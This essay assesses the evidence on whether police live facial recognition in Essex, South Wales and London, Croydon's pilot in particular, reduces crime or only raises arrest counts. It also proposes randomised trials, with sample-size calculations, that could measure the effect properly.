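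The London figures, from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), show that most arrests have legal consequences, but not that the police solved over 1,000 new cases. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts. Many of them had presumably already been charged and had missed a hearing or broken a condition. Arresting them restarts an old case, which matters to the victim but may have little effect on future crime.

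### Essex and South Wales

The Cambridge researchers who ran the Chelmsford accuracy trial also studied whether deployments affected crime levels. This was one of three studies they carried out for Essex Police between January and June 2025, Biometric Update reports. According to Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology and has an interest in a negative result, the study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments. Essex Police has published no competing account, and its guide to the results covers accuracy and differences between groups but not crime.

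The finding is hard to interpret without details of the comparison areas and the statistical power, which these summaries don't give. A rough calculation suggests the power may have been low. The force ran 76 deployments in about a year, or roughly 37 in six months. Suppose the streets around a deployment have three recorded crimes on an ordinary day. The researchers would then expect 111 crimes over 37 days if the cameras had no effect. Even if they knew that number exactly, crime would have to fall by at least about a quarter for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would probably miss a 10% fall, which would still be worth having.

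So the result is good evidence against a large effect in Essex, but only weak evidence against a modest one. If the detection rate was as low as 51%, we also can't infer much from the result about what a better-placed camera would achieve.

Computer Weekly reports that Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the South Wales trials of 2017 to 2020 could not quantify what impact, if any, the technology had on crime prevention. The trials were badly suited to measuring this because the force kept changing its watchlists and had extra officers on the streets. The researchers thought the watchlist seemed to make a difference, but could not identify how or why.

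The early London trials did not measure their effect on crime either. Yeung and Li criticise NPL's 2019 report on the trials for saying that the technology would help make London safer without explaining how they supported this. The Metropolitan Police replied that its testing between 2016 and 2020 was limited, and that it had been sending the cameras to crime hotspots since the end of 2023.

### Croydon's 10.5%

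The strongest public claim about crime concerns the fixed cameras in Croydon. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, and that offences of violence against women and girls were 21% lower.

The force compared Croydon's crime figures only with earlier figures for Croydon. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) notes that the force offered no evidence directly linking the fall to facial recognition. Crime was also changing elsewhere in London. The city had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The police commissioner, Mark Rowley, partly credited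 facial recognition, along with detective work and action against organised crime. If crime fell by 8% in similar town centres without fixed cameras, the cameras could account for at most 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall.

The choice of site is another problem. The force selected Croydon because it was a crime hotspot and earlier deployments there had gone well. Crime tends to fall anyway in places chosen after an unusually bad period, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If some of the earlier deployments took place in the comparison period, both periods had facial recognition, which could hide part of a real effect. The 21% fall is also the largest of any category the force examined, and chance usually exaggerates the largest of several results.

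The cameras were probably on for too little time to explain the whole fall in crime by direct deterrence. The pilot made 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes, which took about 101 hours. The cameras were on only during operations, about 2% of the six months. Even if crime was three times as frequent in those hours as in the others, less than 7% of offences would have occurred during them, so preventing every one could not have reduced crime by 10.5%. The cameras could explain the whole fall only if they also had an effect when they were off, either because the people arrested would have gone on offending or because other people saw the cameras on the lampposts and assumed they were always on.

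Both are possible. The force says that 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, so many of those arrested had offended locally, but that figure covers only past offences. To estimate prevented crime, the force would need to know how often these people would have offended again in the following weeks and how long each one spent in custody. The three prison sentences it mentions range from 4 to 18 months, but it presumably chose those cases because they ended in prison.

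Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that the force said information on the pilot would appear in its annual report, due around October 2026. The force used the pilot to argue for more cameras before publishing that report. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, on the planned expansion into London's West End, states that in Croydon "the results speak for themselves".

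### What other research suggests

Few studies measure how police facial recognition affects crime, and most of those cover American forces, which generally use it to search stored photographs after an offence. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020, and reported in the journal *Cities* in 2024 that rates of homicide and felony violence fell where police adopted the technology. Cities that buy it may also hire detectives or reorganise their police in the same years, and researchers can separate those effects only if they have data on them. *The Efficacy of Police Facial Recognition Technology*, a student paper by Taliaferro (2025), used local bans in Massachusetts to study the technology and found mixed effects. Neither study is much evidence of what happens when a British force scans pedestrians from a van.

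Automated number plate readers are a closer parallel because they check passing vehicles against a list of wanted ones. *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that well-designed field experiments consistently find no greater deterrent effect from patrols with plate readers than from ordinary patrols.

A newer American working paper by Mourtgos and Adams is more favourable. It compares 216 police agencies that installed fixed plate readers with 3,108 that did not, and estimates that vehicle theft fell by 11% and the arrest rate for it rose by 15.9%. West (2026) points out in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, written for the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, that the arrest rate began rising in the three months before the cameras arrived, which Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge. Something else was therefore probably raising the arrest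 rate. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole rise to the cameras, and the same mistake is possible with Croydon's figures.

There is far more research on ordinary surveillance cameras. Piza reports that crime fell by about 13% on average compared with areas without cameras, but finds no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras that staff watched live reduced crime by about 15%, while unwatched ones had no significant effect. Where police combined cameras with measures such as directed patrols or better street lighting, crime fell by about 34%. Two later evaluations of cameras combined only with another police technology, such as plate readers, found no significant reduction.

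This is mildly encouraging for facial recognition, since officers stand near the cameras and respond to alerts within seconds. It also makes the cameras' effect hard to measure, because the officers' presence may cause most of any fall in crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable* (2025) studied short, highly visible police crackdowns, lasting 30 minutes to eight hours, in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza. The average crackdown reduced violent crime nearby by 35%, mainly by deterrence. The effect ended when the officers left, and crime did not shift to later hours. A facial recognition van arrives with a similar group of officers, so crime might fall just as much if they left the cameras off.

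### Who would have been caught anyway

Arrest counts have the same gap. Jason Perry, Croydon's mayor, said the pilot's arrest figures showed that the technology was "helping to make our streets safer", Computer Weekly reports. The figures give the number of people officers arrested beside the cameras, but not how many of them the police would have found that month anyway by visiting their homes or stopping them for something else.

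The force's own announcement includes a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years after missing a court hearing over an assault in 2004, so ordinary methods had clearly failed. The cameras also picked out a man on 7 October who had been wanted over events on 8 September. The police might well have found him by November without the cameras.

Eight facial recognition deployments in Croydon led to 64 arrests. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police, says the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without the technology, Biometric Update reports. That is very likely true if the officers had stood on the same pavement. Essex Police makes a similar comparison with an officer who stands on a high street holding pictures of 1,000 wanted people. But nobody looks for fugitives that way, so the proper comparison is with the same officers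 spending the same hours on the usual methods, such as calling at addresses, checking with relatives and following up tips.

If ten officers attended each Croydon operation (the force does not give the number), they would have spent about 1,010 hours making 173 arrests, or just under six hours per arrest, not counting camera staff or equipment. If half of those people would have been arrested that month anyway, each additional arrest would have taken nearly 12 officer-hours. A force could check its records to see whether ordinary enquiries take more or less time per arrest. The British Transport Police trial on London's railways led to no arrests from alerts, so its results set no upper limit on the officer time needed per arrest.

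Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that without such figures nobody can prove that the technology does more for public safety than policing without it. Garbett wants the force to stop using it immediately. The missing comparison would not justify that demand by itself, because it leaves the benefit unknown rather than showing that there is none.

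#### When finding people is the purpose

Police can reply that the technology isn't meant to reduce crime. Essex Police says its purpose is to find people who are wanted or at risk of harm, more efficiently than officers otherwise could, so that those officers can do other work. On this view, arresting a rape suspect is worthwhile even if the crime rate doesn't change, because the victim has a right to a trial and the courts cannot hold one without the defendant.

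This is a good reply to critics who treat an unchanged crime rate as proof of failure, since warrant officers aren't judged by local burglary figures either. It also makes the Cambridge result on crime much less damaging. But a force that makes this argument still has to compare the cameras with ordinary methods to show that they work "more efficiently". And it cannot defend the cameras by this purpose alone when crime stays level and then claim credit when crime falls, as the Metropolitan Police did in Croydon.

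A force that only wants to know whether the cameras help it find people could randomise its watchlist. Watchlists are always selective, so for less serious warrants the force could randomly choose half of the eligible people for the list for three months, then count how many people in each half officers arrest by any means. The difference would be the number arrested because of the cameras. Suspects in violent or sexual offences would always be on the list.

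### A trial that could measure the effect on crime

Police have run randomised trials of patrols for years. *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence* describes a 90-day trial in 2020 on 20 small areas in Southend, where Essex Police now deploys its facial recognition vans. Each day a random draw decided which areas received an extra foot patrol. Counting each area separately, this produced 720 days with the patrol and 1,080 without, and officers followed the draw 98% of the time. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* also compared patrolled and unpatrolled days, an approach called a *crossover design*, in many forces, 11 of which randomised their patrols.

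A trial of facial recognition needs one more condition. Each day, a site would be randomly assigned officers with facial recognition, the same number of officers without it, or only normal policing. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of the technology, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the officers. If a force usually announces deployments in advance, as Essex does, it should announce the police operation in the same way with and without facial recognition. Otherwise, the notice could drive offenders away in only one of those conditions.

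Researchers would count crimes at the site and in the surrounding streets, to find out whether offenders had moved. Nearby crime can also fall, because people don't know exactly where an operation ends. The count should continue for some days afterwards, in case offenders wait for the operation to finish.

A crossover trial, which compares days with cameras to days without, would underestimate the effect of arrests that reduce crime on later days. If the cameras lead to the arrest of a prolific shoplifter on Monday, the shops also benefit on Tuesday, even if the cameras are off that day. This problem matters less for patrols. Comparing days therefore measures deterrence, but measuring the effect of arrests requires randomly assigning some towns to have the cameras for months and others to go without.

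#### How many days it would take

West Midlands PCC's *Violent Crime Hotspot Policing RCT* (2023), a trial plan from the office of the region's police and crime commissioner, used past crime counts to estimate how long a trial must last to detect reductions of different sizes. A simple version works for facial recognition. If a site averages λ₁ crimes a day with officers alone and λ₂ with officers and cameras, the number of days needed in each condition is about:

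days = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose again that the site averages three crimes a day with officers alone. If the cameras reduce crime by 13%, the average reduction for ordinary surveillance cameras, λ₂ is 2.61 and the formula gives about 290 days.

| Fall in crime due to the cameras | Days needed with cameras | Time at Essex's pace of 76 deployments a year |
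|---|---|---|
| 34% | about 38 | six months |
| 13% | about 290 | nearly four years |
| 5% | about 2,040 | 27 years |

The trial would need the same number of days with officers alone. The formula also assumes that crimes occur independently, but they tend to cluster, for example on a Saturday night or when one thief visits several shops. If this doubles the variance, the number of days needed doubles too.

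Quieter sites need much longer trials. The violence hot spots in Southend averaged 0.13 crimes a day without the patrol, and at that rate, detecting a 13% fall would take about 6,700 days in each condition. Displacement is also hard to detect. If all of the 0.39 crimes a day that the cameras prevented moved to surrounding streets that normally have nine crimes a day, crime there would rise by about 4%, which would take about 950 days to detect.

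One force cannot do this alone in a reasonable time, but the 13 forces using the technology by March 2026 could do it together in a year. To reach 580 days with cameras, a total that allows for clustering, each force would need to contribute about 45, less than one a week, and as many days with officers alone. Essex already runs more deployments than that. The main extra cost would be the officers on days when the cameras are off, but they would be doing useful work by patrolling a busy town centre.

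The Home Office could also use its purchase of 40 more vans to measure the effect of arrests. When Statewatch reported on the plan, it was unknown which forces would get the vans or when. Since the vans are unlikely to arrive everywhere at once, the Home Office could randomly choose the order in which forces get them and ask every force to name its sites beforehand. It could then compare crime at the sites of forces that have a van with crime at the sites of forces still waiting.
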